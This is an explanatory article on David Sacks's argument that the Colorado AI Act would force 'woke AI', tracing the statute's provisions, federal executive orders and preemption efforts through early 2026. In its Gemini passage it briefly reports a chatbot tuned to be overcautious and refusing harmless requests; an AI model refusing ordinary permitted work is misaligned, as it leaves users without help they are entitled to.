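# David Sacks's criticism of the Colorado AI Act as "woke AI" regulation

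## The Colorado law and the politics of AI bias before October 2025

The Colorado AI Act (Senate Bill 24-205) was a state law against discrimination by artificial intelligence systems. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it in May 2024, making Colorado the first US state with a broad legal framework for AI. The act set duties for companies that make or use AI for decisions about jobs, loans, housing and other important matters. Legislators postponed those duties in 2025, and on May 14, 2026, before they took effect, Polis signed a narrower law to replace them (law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026).

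By autumn 2025, the Colorado AI Act had drawn national attention. David Sacks, a technology investor and President Donald Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, called it a leading example of "woke" AI regulation, arguing that it would make developers build political bias into their models. Critics use "woke AI" for models that they say put progressive commitments, especially to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), ahead of accuracy.

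### The text of the act

The central term in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) is algorithmic discrimination. The bill defines it as any condition in which the use of an AI system "results in an ..." that disfavors a person or group because of a protected characteristic. It lists twelve characteristics: age, color, disability, ethnicity, genetic information, limited proficiency in English, national origin, race, religion, reproductive health, sex and veteran status. It also covers any other classification that Colorado or federal law protects. Most of the list is familiar from older civil rights law. Limited English proficiency is less familiar because the main federal statutes do not name it, and plaintiffs have usually had to argue that a language rule discriminates by national origin.

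American discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, as when an employer refuses to hire women for a warehouse job. Disparate impact comes from a rule that is neutral on its face, such as requiring a high school diploma for a job, an example the law firm Taft uses in *Executive Order 14281*. If members of some protected groups are statistically less likely to have a diploma, the requirement excludes them more often, even though the employer didn't intend it to.

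The Supreme Court first accepted a disparate-impact claim in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, and the theory later spread to housing and credit, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig recounts in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*. Congress wrote it into Title VII, the federal employment discrimination law, in 1991. An employer can defend a requirement that produces unequal outcomes by showing that it relates to the job and serves a business necessity. The theory matters for software because a model that is not given an applicant's race can still reject more applicants of one race if it relies on something that correlates with race, such as a postal code.

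Colorado's definition of algorithmic discrimination covers "unlawful" treatment or impact, but legislators did not define "unlawful." The most natural reading is that it means only what other law already forbids, so uneven approval rates at a bank would not by themselves be algorithmic discrimination. But a company could not easily tell what was unlawful for a characteristic such as English proficiency, which has little settled disparate-impact law.

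Most of the act's duties applied only to high-risk AI systems, meaning those that made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in making one. A consequential decision was one with a material legal or similarly significant effect on a Colorado resident's access to education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or on the cost or terms of any of these. The act defined "substantial factor" broadly. An AI output qualified if it assisted in the decision and could alter the outcome, and the definition included any AI-generated content about a person that was used as a basis for the decision. A recruiter who pasted résumés into a general-purpose language model and asked for a ranking would have made the model a high-risk system, even if its maker had not built it for hiring.

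The act had a separate exclusion for chatbots that inform consumers, answer their questions or make recommendations, provided that the chatbot's use policy "prohibits generating content that is discriminatory or harmful". This condition was the closest the act came to a rule on what a chatbot may write, but it had little effect. A chatbot lost the exclusion if it became a substantial factor in a consequential decision, and a chatbot that played no such part was not a high-risk system anyway, whatever its use policy. Companies also had to make sure consumers knew they were dealing with an AI system, unless that was obvious.

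The act divided responsibility for high-risk systems between the developer, which makes or substantially modifies the system, and the deployer, which uses it. A developer had to take reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, but only if those risks came from the system's "intended and contracted uses". In the recruiter's case, the text suggests that the model's developer would have owed this duty only if it had intended and agreed to the model's use in hiring.

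Most of a developer's other obligations involved documentation. The developer had to give deployers summaries of the training data, the system's known limitations, a description of how it had tested for and mitigated discrimination, and instructions for use and monitoring. It also had to publish a statement on how it managed discrimination risks. If it learned that its system had caused algorithmic discrimination, or probably had, it had ninety days to tell the attorney general and known deployers. It could withhold trade secrets. None of these provisions prescribed a particular output or method of correction, though a developer could hardly have completed the documents without looking for bias and deciding what to do about it.

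The law placed heavier duties on deployers than on developers, and it did not limit deployers' duty of care to intended and contracted uses. Deployers had to run a risk management program in line with a recognized framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and complete an impact assessment every year and after any substantial modification. They had to tell people in advance that AI would play a part in a decision. Anyone who received an adverse decision was entitled to the main reasons for it, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Deployers with fewer than fifty employees were exempt from the program and assessment requirements if they did not train the system on their own data and met other conditions.

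Several provisions softened the act's requirements. Reasonable care is a standard for a company's conduct, so a company could produce uneven outcomes and still have complied. In an enforcement case, a developer or deployer that had met the act's specific requirements would have been presumed to have used reasonable care unless the attorney general rebutted that presumption. A company that found and cured a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review had a further defense if it otherwise followed a recognized risk framework.

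Legislators also excluded two uses of high-risk systems from the definition of algorithmic discrimination. A company could use such a system solely to test itself for discrimination, or solely to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". The second exemption allowed companies to expand their pools for these purposes but did not require it. It was still one-sided, because a company that widened its pool for another reason had no equivalent assurance.

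Another clause ruled out any obligation that would adversely affect freedom of speech or of the press. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, and could treat a violation as an unfair trade practice under state consumer protection law. Private citizens could not sue under the act, but it left their existing claims, such as those for employment discrimination, unchanged.

### A reluctant signature and a delay

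The bill's sponsors introduced it on April 10, 2024, and it cleared both chambers by May 8, with a House vote of 41 to 22, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Polis signed it on May 17 and sent lawmakers a letter about his reservations. He was concerned that state-level regulation in "a patchwork across the country" could hold back innovation and competition (The Colorado Sun, 2024). His more basic objection was that the law would regulate the results of using AI "regardless of intent", while discrimination law generally looks for intentional conduct, according to Route Fifty's *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations* (2024). He asked legislators to re-examine the idea before the law took effect. The contrast was somewhat overdrawn, because disparate-impact claims had covered unintended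 discrimination in hiring for half a century.

The Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, told Polis that the act's definition of AI could cover all software and that consumers would appeal any decision they disliked. Consumer advocates thought the act was too weak. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, criticized its enforcement provisions and its exemption for small businesses, but called the bill as good as he could have hoped for. None of the objections that The Colorado Sun collected concerned the political content of AI models' answers.

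Polis had told reporters that delaying the law's start until February 1, 2026 would leave time to improve it. In a special session in August 2025, legislators settled for a further delay instead. The Senate passed SB 25B-004 on August 25, the House passed it the next day, and Polis signed it on August 28, as Plural Policy's *SB 25B-004* (2025) records. The bill kept the title "Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems", but according to the final fiscal note, Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-004* (2025), it moved the start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026. When Sacks criticized the act that autumn, no company had yet had to comply with it, so there was no enforcement record to check predictions against.

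### AI bias in national politics

Bias in AI had meanwhile become a partisan subject in Washington. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), committed federal AI policy to "advancing equity and civil rights". Biden warned in the order about AI that deepened discrimination in hiring, housing and health care. Colorado's legislators covered all three fields in their law a few months later.

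Google gave critics of such language their best-known example in February 2024, when its Gemini chatbot produced historically inaccurate pictures of people and the company suspended the feature. The Google executive Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) gave two causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, because its users live all over the world, but had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. The episode is good evidence that tuning for diversity can make a model less accurate, but poor evidence about the Colorado act, because Polis signed the act three months later and Raghavan attributed the tuning to product considerations and did not mention legal pressure.

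Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's order. He issued his own order, published that month in the Federal Register (2025), calling for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He also gave Sacks, his Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, a leading part in drafting a national AI action plan. Sacks had been an early executive at PayPal, founded the workplace software company Yammer and co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures. Trump had chosen him for the post in December 2024, and the press came to call him the "AI and crypto czar". The post gave him influence over policy but no power to issue regulations.

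In April, Trump issued an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". He told agencies to deprioritize enforcement of every statute and regulation that includes such liability. He argued that the threat of it pushes businesses to "consider race and engage in racial balancing", and so produces the discrimination that civil rights law exists to prevent. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so the disparate-impact provision of Title VII stayed in force and private plaintiffs could still rely on it. But Trump also instructed the attorney general to determine whether federal law preempts (displaces) state laws that impose disparate-impact liability. Colorado's act was an obvious candidate for that review because its central definition includes the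 word "impact".

The word "woke" entered federal AI policy on July 23, 2025, when Trump signed an executive order published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). He defined DEI in AI to include distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating racial or sexual representation in a model's outputs, and incorporating concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. His first example was a model that had changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. This matches the Gemini affair, although he did not name the product. "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models," Trump said that day, according to Axios, *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). Brookings, a research institute, described his view as the inverse of Biden's and asked what a ban on "ideological dogmas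 such as DEI" would mean in practice.

The order's requirements were narrower than its language and applied only to federal purchasing. Agencies were to buy only large language models that met two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Vendors could meet the second by disclosing any ideological judgments, for example by releasing the system prompt, the standing instructions that steer a model. A vendor that broke these terms and failed to fix the problem could lose the contract and have to pay to remove its model. Trump wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models" in the private market, and he left state AI laws unchanged.

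Congress had considered those laws three weeks earlier. In May 2025 the House of Representatives had passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, which Senate Republicans recast as a condition on federal funding. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, to remove it from the bill. Blackburn argued that Congress should not stop states from protecting their citizens before it had passed protections of its own. The opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, because supporters of the moratorium, including its chief Senate advocate, Ted Cruz, joined the majority after a compromise with Blackburn collapsed. Even so, nearly every Republican senator was now on record against the measure, and anyone who wanted to revive federal preemption had to give them a reason to change their votes.

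## What Sacks argued in October and November 2025, and how it compares with the law

On October 3, 2025, Sacks discussed the moratorium's defeat on All-In, the podcast he still hosted with three other investors. In the episode, *Biggest LBO Ever, SPAC 2.0, Open Source AI Models*, he blamed the defeat partly on Republican anger at technology companies, which he said had censored conservatives. He thought the anger was justified but the vote was a mistake. He argued to Republicans that without a federal standard, Democratic states would ban algorithmic discrimination and the country would see "the return of woke AI at the state level", and he used Colorado as his main example.

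### The argument on three podcasts

Sacks began by noting that legislators in all fifty states had introduced AI bills that year, more than a thousand in total, and that 118 had become law. He thought California's new SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to report on catastrophic risks, would be tolerable on its own, but that fifty versions of it would be a trap for startups. He saw Colorado as an example of what states would do next.

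Sacks said the Colorado act banned disparate impact on protected groups and let the attorney general pursue the developer of a model as well as the business using it. He gave the example of a mortgage officer who judges applicants by credit rating and financial holdings, using a form that never mentions race. If approval rates still differed by race, he said, the decisions could count as discriminatory, and the developer could be liable even though its model had given a truthful answer. He saw no way for developers to comply except "to build in a new DEI layer into the models", a remark that MeriTalk, a government technology publication, also reported. He meant a filter to stop a model from giving answers that might have a disparate impact. "So we're back to woke AI again," he said, calling that "the whole point of this Colorado law".

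On October 14, Sacks wrote in a post on X that the AI company Anthropic was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy", according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025). The post was about Anthropic's political strategy and did not mention Colorado.

He made a broader claim about Colorado on October 24, in the All-In Podcast episode *NBA Gambling Scandal, Tesla Trillion Dollar Vote, Billionaire Tax, Amazon Robots*. He said the state had "effectively prohibited models from saying something bad about a protected group". He wondered whether the protection for people with limited English meant that a model could not disparage illegal immigrants, but said he didn't know. He added that California and Illinois had now adopted the concept of algorithmic discrimination too.

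The last version of Sacks's argument appeared on November 3 in a16z's *David Sacks* (2025), an interview on the podcast of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Sacks asked how a developer could foresee every use of its tool, especially when the output was "100% true and accurate", according to the transcript in StationLM's *Replay 2025* (2026). He said a developer trying to comply would have to withhold, sanitize or distort true answers. He now thought "woke AI" was too mild a term and preferred "Orwellian AI", meaning AI "that lies to you, that distorts an answer" to suit whoever is in power. He called this the biggest risk of AI, ahead of runaway superintelligence.

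### The argument against the statute's text

Sacks included the word "unlawful" when he described the act's definition on October 3, but he left it out of his mortgage example. The omission matters because unequal outcomes alone don't make a lender's conduct unlawful. A plaintiff has to tie them to a particular policy, and a lender whose credit criteria predict default then has a good defense of business necessity.

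Accuracy is not a complete defense, though, and Sacks had a point here. A court can find an accurate lending criterion unlawful if another would serve the lender just as well with less harm to a protected group. Employers have faced that rule since the 1970s, long before Colorado's law. "Truthful" is also an imprecise word for a credit model, which estimates a probability rather than reporting a fact about an applicant. Two models can be equally accurate overall and still approve different people.

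He was also right that the act exposed developers to liability. Older civil rights law is aimed mainly at whoever makes the decision, and Sacks argued that because discrimination was already illegal, there was no need to regulate the toolmaker too. The case for including developers is that a lender that buys a model may not know how the vendor trained or tested it. But the act required developers only to take reasonable care over foreseeable risks from "intended and contracted uses". That largely answers the question Sacks asked on November 3, because a developer did not have to anticipate everything a customer might do and could forbid lending decisions in its contracts.

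The documentation rules were less clear. They required developers to describe how they had mitigated risks from "reasonably foreseeable deployment", a wider phrase than the one limiting the duty of care. The maker of a general-purpose model could guess that some loan officer would use it to rank applicants. It is hard to tell from the text whether the maker then had to provide documentation.

Sacks's claim about "saying something bad" has the least support. The duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination attached only to high-risk systems, so it did not cover a chatbot that insulted a group but did not decide matters such as loans or jobs. The act listed limited English proficiency, but not immigration status, among its protected characteristics. Its condition on chatbots' use policies had little practical effect, and its free-speech clause counted against Sacks's claim.

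### The mortgage example with numbers

The question Sacks raised would not have come up for many mortgage lenders. The act treated a bank or credit union as compliant if its examiners already applied equivalent rules on high-risk AI, including audits for discrimination. It also excluded systems developed by companies under the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which supervises Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two giant buyers of American mortgages. The example works best for a nonbank lender that buys a model a vendor sells for mortgage underwriting.

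Suppose that 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply. The model uses race-neutral credit criteria and approves 60% of group A and 42% of group B. These figures and all those in the table below are invented.

The gap of 18 percentage points would not in itself have violated the act, but a careful lender could not have ignored it. In its impact assessment, the lender would have had to analyze whether the model posed a foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination and record what it had done about that risk. In practice, that would have meant finding out which criterion caused the gap, checking that it predicted default, and looking for a substitute. Rejected applicants could have asked for human review where feasible. Because the vendor had sold the model for this purpose, it would also have owed reasonable care, and would have had to tell the lender how it had tested for discrimination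 and what limitations it knew of. The act did not require either company to make the approval rates equal.

If the lender finds that length of credit history accounts for much of the gap, and that a record of paying rent on time predicts default equally well, it could use the rent record instead. Or it could keep the old criteria and lower the passing score for group B alone.

| Invented example | Group A approved | Group B approved | Total loans | Default rate |
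|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original criteria | 60 | 42 | 102 | 3% |
| Rent record replaces length of credit history | 55 | 47 | 102 | 3% |
| Lower passing score for group B only | 60 | 60 | 120 | 4% |

If the lender uses the rent record, it makes as many loans as before at the same risk and applies one rule to everybody, which is the kind of change disparate-impact law encourages. If it uses the lower passing score, it treats two people with identical scores differently because of their group. If the groups are racial, that is disparate treatment, which federal lending law prohibits, and the Colorado act's definition covered unlawful "differential treatment" as well as impact. So a vendor that installed the crudest kind of DEI layer to satisfy Colorado would have created a new legal problem for itself and its customer. The lender might have tried to invoke the act's exemption for expanding a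 customer pool to increase diversity, which the federal government later challenged in court, but a state exemption is no defense to a federal claim.

The swap raises difficulties because five fewer people in group A get a loan and the lender chose the new criterion partly for its effect on the two groups. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven for throwing out a firefighters' promotion exam after white candidates outscored minority candidates. The line between repairing an unfair test and balancing results by race is therefore contested, and Colorado gave companies little guidance on where it lies. A vendor worried about a state investigation might well have narrowed the gap further than the law required and accepted a less accurate model. This is the strongest part of Sacks's case, but it supports a warning about incentives, not his much stronger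 claim that a DEI layer was the only way to comply.

### The sponsor and the law's defenders

Sacks's claim about the purpose of the act is hard to reconcile with its sponsor's conduct. Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader of the Colorado Senate, described the act in Regulatory Oversight Podcast's *AI, Algorithms, and Accountability* (2026) as basically a disclosure and transparency bill with some risk assessments. He said companies would make mistakes with a new technology and "it's really asking them to try". His own proposal is better evidence than this description, since sponsors tend to describe their bills favorably. In the special session of August 2025, weeks before Sacks spoke, Rodriguez proposed dropping the duty of care and the risk assessments, leaving disclosures and a right to correct wrong data. If his whole aim had been to push DEI into models, he would probably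 not have offered to give up the provision that Sacks said did this.

Civil liberties groups supported that slimmer bill, which they called the AI Sunshine Act. EPIC, a privacy organization, said it kept only the most important individual rights. In ACLU of Colorado's *Coloradans Announce AI Sunshine Act to Protect Communities from Tech Discrimination*, David Seligman of the workers' rights group Towards Justice talked about inflated rents and refused medical care. The groups were concerned about how people are affected when software helps make decisions about them, not about chatbots' opinions.

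The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) defended the original act but wanted a stronger one. It argued that automated systems repeatedly have an unfair disparate impact on vulnerable groups, and that impact assessments make companies look for problems before a victim comes forward. It also objected that the act would presume companies following it had used reasonable care, which might make it harder for individuals to prove discrimination. That concern seems misplaced, because the presumption applied only in cases brought by the attorney general.

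Others shared Sacks's concern that the act was vague. JD Supra's *OFCCP Week in Review* (2024), a newsletter for practitioners, called the act a "nightmare" in its report on the signing, complaining that it went beyond existing civil rights law and was full of ambiguous definitions. Rodriguez himself conceded on the Regulatory Oversight Podcast that the provisions on bias and disparate impact needed fine-tuning. He recalled a person who photographed medical equipment for a website and was told by a lawyer that the act applied, because it mentioned health care. Rodriguez thought the advice absurd, but companies act on such advice, so the law can cause over-correction whatever its sponsor intended. He also hoped that lawmakers would add more liability as the technology matured, which gives some support to Sacks's view that the first state laws were only a beginning.

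### California and Illinois

Both states that Sacks named had adopted rules on discrimination by automated systems, but their rules were narrower than Colorado's. California's Civil Rights Council, which writes regulations under the state's employment and housing discrimination laws, had issued rules on automated decisions in employment that took effect on October 1, 2025. Sacks described the council as an agency that deals with housing, but these rules cover hiring, promotion and other employment decisions. They apply existing state discrimination law to employers and their agents. A software vendor that screens applicants on an employer's behalf can count as an agent, so the rules can apply to some developers, but only when they do part of the employer's job.

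Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's House Bill 3773 in August 2024, three months after Polis signed the Colorado act and more than a year before Sacks suggested, as if it were news, that Illinois was following Colorado's lead. The law, effective January 1, 2026, forbids employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against workers or applicants because of a protected characteristic, or to use zip codes as a stand-in for one. Employers must also give notice when they use AI for employment decisions.

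Sacks was right that the idea was spreading, and the Illinois law explicitly refers to effects. But neither state had copied Colorado's general duty of care for developers, which his argument about a DEI layer depended on. Neither state's rules limit what a chatbot may tell the public about a protected group.

### Evidence of bias in the models

The conversation on October 24 began with evidence that models were already biased. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), researchers led by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, tested whether language models have coherent values or merely parrot opinions. They gave a model pairs of outcomes, made it choose one from each pair, and checked whether a single scale of preferences (a utility function) could explain its choices. They varied the number of people in each outcome to calculate an exchange rate. If a model is as likely to choose saving one person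 from one country as saving twenty from another, its exchange rate between the two groups is twenty to one.

*Frontier LLM Race Sex Exchange Rates*, a summary of later work by a pseudonymous analyst called Arctotherium, reports roughly that result for OpenAI's GPT-4o when the choice was between Nigerians and Americans. Pakistanis, Indians, Brazilians and Chinese ranked after Nigerians, followed by Japanese and then several European nationalities, with Americans last. Arctotherium applied a similar method to newer models and found only one that valued people about equally across race and sex. The All-In hosts identified it as Grok 4 Fast, from Elon Musk's xAI, and said that several of the others, including GPT-5, had ranked white people last.

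The exchange rates need careful reading, and the original paper soon attracted critics, including the bloggers Nostalgebraist and Olli. The forced-choice format is a weakness because the model cannot answer that two lives are worth the same. A slight but consistent preference can therefore become a large ratio once researchers fit a curve to the answers. A preference between imaginary rescues also does not show how the same model would rank real mortgage applicants.

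Sacks was more careful about this research than about Colorado. He said several times that nobody had briefed him on the method and that he wanted to speak to the researchers first, but that the findings would be very concerning if they held up. He suggested three sources for the bias: training data such as Wikipedia, the politics of the companies' staff, and corporate DEI programs. He did not include state law, and he also said that AI companies had probably not had time to implement Colorado's requirements, which would make that law a very unlikely cause.

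The findings therefore cannot show that the act caused woke AI, though they do make it more plausible that models can absorb political or demographic bias without anyone ordering it. They are also in some tension with the rest of his argument, because the act protected people of every race and both sexes. If a lender had used a model that marked down white or male applicants, the attorney general could have treated that as algorithmic discrimination, and the testing that the act encouraged could have revealed it.

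### Federal purchasing and separate models for each state

David Friedberg, another host of the All-In Podcast, said that people disagree about what is bias and what is fact, and he did not want a regulator from either party to decide. Sacks agreed, and said that the Trump administration had not tried to. The July order on woke AI covered only what the government buys. Companies could make their models as woke as they liked, Sacks said on the podcast, but "we're not gonna buy your defective product". Colorado, by contrast, was in his view using the law to require a bias.

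The distinction between a customer and a regulator is real and matches the text of the order. It is weaker in practice if developers prefer to maintain one model for everyone, because a large customer's conditions can then affect the public too. Sacks had made the same argument about state law three weeks earlier on the All-In Podcast, saying that California's emission standards had spread across the country because carmakers could not build different cars for different states. When his co-host Jason Calacanis objected that carmakers had done so, Sacks replied, "You wanna have a DEI model for Colorado?"

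All-In Predictions (2025), a website that scores forecasts made on the show, treated this as a prediction that AI companies would release separate versions of their models for such states, and judged in November 2025 that it was too early to tell. Rodriguez's experience with privacy law suggests a different outcome. He told the Regulatory Oversight Podcast that companies facing several state laws tend to adopt the strictest and apply it everywhere. If they had done the same with AI, Colorado's rules could have shaped products sold in Texas and Florida, a more practical worry for Republican senators than a separate model for Colorado.

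## How the argument became federal policy, November 2025 to March 2026

Sacks also wanted one federal standard because he thought fifty sets of rules would be expensive to follow, startups could afford the expense less easily than large companies, and the lost time would help China. These reasons were unlikely to persuade Republicans who were angry at technology companies, but the warning about woke AI gave them a separate reason to support a federal standard. According to MeriTalk, Sacks said the moratorium's defeat "benefits the blue states who are in the lead" on AI regulation. He expected more Republicans to "come on board" once they saw what those states were doing.

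The complaint about fifty rulebooks applies to any state AI law, however sensible, because it concerns the number of laws. The complaint about woke AI concerns what Colorado required, and would have been just as strong if every state had passed the same law. It supports overriding laws like Colorado's, but not a safety-reporting law such as California's SB 53. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, made this distinction when it asked Congress to separate child safety and transparency rules from "Colorado-style ideological mandates".

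### Trump's posts, a leaked draft and the defense bill

Trump took up the argument in a Truth Social post on November 18, 2025. He wrote that some states were trying to "embed DEI ideology into AI models" and asked readers to remember "Black George Washington", a reference to images generated by Google's Gemini, according to Axios' *Trump backs ban on state AI laws* (2025). He called for one federal standard instead of 50 state ones.

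Trump described the danger more fully the next day at a US-Saudi investment forum. "You'll have one woke State," he said, and companies would then have to make everything woke because they are "forced to take the worst and the most onerous" rules (official transcript, Trump administration, 2025). This was Sacks's point about the market power of Democratic states, and Trump praised Sacks's work in the same passage.

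That day the administration also circulated a six-page draft executive order, according to Hendrix's *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws* (2025). The draft warned that Colorado's law might force AI models to "embed DEI in their programming" and produce false results. It also attacked California's reporting law and "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy", language close to Sacks's October post about Anthropic. The draft soon leaked, and the White House apparently set it aside while Congress considered a bill, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025).

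Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, wanted to put preemption into the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. Republicans began the attempt on November 20 without publishing the text, as the legal researcher Charlie Bullock noted a few days later in *AI Federalism* (2025). Sacks led the final push, with support from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz.

The National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025) records that 36 attorneys general from both parties wrote to congressional leaders on November 25 to oppose a federal ban on state AI laws. They warned of "disastrous consequences" if AI went unregulated, according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025). New York's Letitia James, a Democrat, led the effort with colleagues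 from North Carolina, Utah and New Hampshire, the last two Republicans. Members of the armed services committees also resisted. Insurance Journal's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) reported that Scalise conceded on December 2 that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the measure.

A bare ban on state laws also raised a legal problem. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute, pointed out that Congress has usually supplied a federal rule when it displaced state law. The Supreme Court has held that Congress cannot just forbid states to legislate in a field; it must also regulate private parties in that field. Some proposals included narrow federal standards. But supporters of preemption were asking Republicans to give up state laws before they could see what would replace them, and two months of warnings about woke AI had not overcome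 that obstacle.

### Sacks's post of December 8

Trump then returned to the executive order, promising on December 8 to establish "one rulebook" for AI. Sacks defended the plan the same day in a long post on X. He denied that it was an "AI amnesty" or a moratorium and called it "a question of jurisdiction", according to Benzinga's *Trump's AI Czar David Sacks Supports President's 'One Rulebook' For The Technology* (2025). He answered the main objections under four headings (child safety, communities, creators and censorship) and added a fifth, competitiveness.

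Sacks listed Colorado, California and Illinois as states that had made developers liable for algorithmic discrimination. He wrote, "This type of ideological meddling is how we ended up with 'black George Washington,'" although no state law had caused the images he was referring to.

Sacks now appealed to conservatives more directly. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative group that campaigns against online censorship, quoted him as telling Republican states that their efforts to protect conservatives from bias would have "limited effectiveness" while California had the most market power. He also warned of "50 different AI models for 50 different states". The two predictions are hard to reconcile, because California can shape what Texans use only if developers do not build a separate model for each state. Both concerns can be valid when applied to paperwork, since a company may have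 to file fifty reports and still design its product around the strictest state's rules.

### The executive order of December 11

Trump signed the order three days later, and it appeared in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He made three complaints about state laws: they created fifty different sets of rules, they increasingly required companies to "embed ideological bias within models", and some reached beyond state borders. Colorado's was the only state law he named. He wrote that it "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups.

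The words "may even" make this a prediction about a law that had not taken effect. The quotation from the statute also omits the preceding word, "unlawful", which Sacks had left out of his mortgage example in October. With that word included, it is much harder to see how the law would lead to false results.

The order gave the attorney general thirty days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. A conflict with the president's policy does not make a state law invalid, so the task force would need a legal ground for each challenge. Trump suggested grounds based on interstate commerce, existing federal regulations, or anything else that made a law unlawful in the attorney general's judgment.

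The secretary of commerce had ninety days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. At a minimum, the list had to include laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may compel disclosures in violation of the Constitution. Colorado's act was the obvious candidate for the first group, but only under Sacks's reading of it.

Trump directed that states on the list lose eligibility for some funding from the Broadband Equity Access and Deployment program, which pays to extend high-speed internet. They would lose "non-deployment" funds, meaning money for purposes other than building networks, to the extent federal law allowed. Other agencies had to consider whether they could withhold discretionary grants from states with conflicting laws unless those states agreed not to enforce them. A state could face financial pressure even if no court had ruled against its law.

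Finally, Trump asked Sacks and the White House science adviser to draft legislation that would preempt conflicting state laws. They were not to propose overriding otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, data center infrastructure, or a state's own purchase and use of AI. Civil rights law was not among these exceptions, though the order left room for "other topics". The leaked draft had contained no such exceptions. Sacks also had a consulting role in the task force, the Commerce list, the review of grants, and new work at two federal commissions.

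### From "woke" to "truthful outputs"

The signed order contains neither "woke" nor "DEI". Its drafters had cut the leaked version's phrase about embedding DEI but kept the claim about false results. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet issued the same day for a wider audience, repeated Trump's "Woke AI" post and described the target as laws that "force companies to embed DEI into their models".

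The change of wording mattered because no federal statute bans selling a woke model, but the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in commerce. Trump told the Commission's chairman to issue a policy statement within ninety days explaining when, not whether, that ban preempts state laws that require "alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models".

Suppose a credit model estimates that an applicant has a 10% chance of default, but a state law forces the developer to report 6%. By this argument, a lender who relies on the lower figure has been misled, so the developer may have committed a deceptive act under federal law. Because the developer cannot obey both laws, the federal one would prevail.

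Applying this to Colorado would have been difficult at each step. The act did not prescribe any particular estimate, and a developer that swapped one predictive criterion for another would produce a different estimate, but not necessarily a less truthful one. Disclosure might also remove the deception, because the Commission usually tests whether a practice is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters. Courts would also not have to accept a policy statement, which only sets out an agency's view of the law.

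### Sacks's legal case

Explaining the order in a Bloomberg interview on December 12, Sacks said the Justice Department would target the most burdensome laws. He was unsure whether that included California's or New York's, but called Colorado's "probably the most excessive", according to Insurance Journal (2025). On Larry Kudlow's program on December 16, he repeated that the Colorado act would push developers toward a DEI layer and said this raised "very serious First Amendment concerns", as reported in Fox Business' *White House AI czar blasts blue states for inserting 'woke ideology'*.

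Sacks gave the fullest account that same day to the radio host Hugh Hewitt. In the interview, transcribed as *David Sacks, President Trump's Czar On AI* (2025), he named the First Amendment and interstate commerce as the best grounds for a lawsuit and said the administration would choose its cases carefully.

The First Amendment argument is that a model's answers, or the developer's choices in shaping them, are speech, which a state may not compel anyone to change. This is most persuasive for a chatbot that discusses politics and weaker for a score that a lender uses to refuse a loan. Governments have long regulated discriminatory decisions, even when people carry them out in words, and the Colorado act's main duties concerned decisions like the lender's.

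The commerce argument starts from Congress's power to regulate trade between states, from which courts have inferred that states may not discriminate against that trade or burden it excessively. Sacks had written on December 8 that a model developed in one state, trained in a second and run in a third is "clearly interstate commerce". Congress may therefore regulate AI, but states may also regulate products from other states when Congress has not acted. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all of the pork sold there came from other states. Hewitt, who supported the order, mentioned Justice Clarence Thomas's dislike of the whole doctrine as another obstacle.

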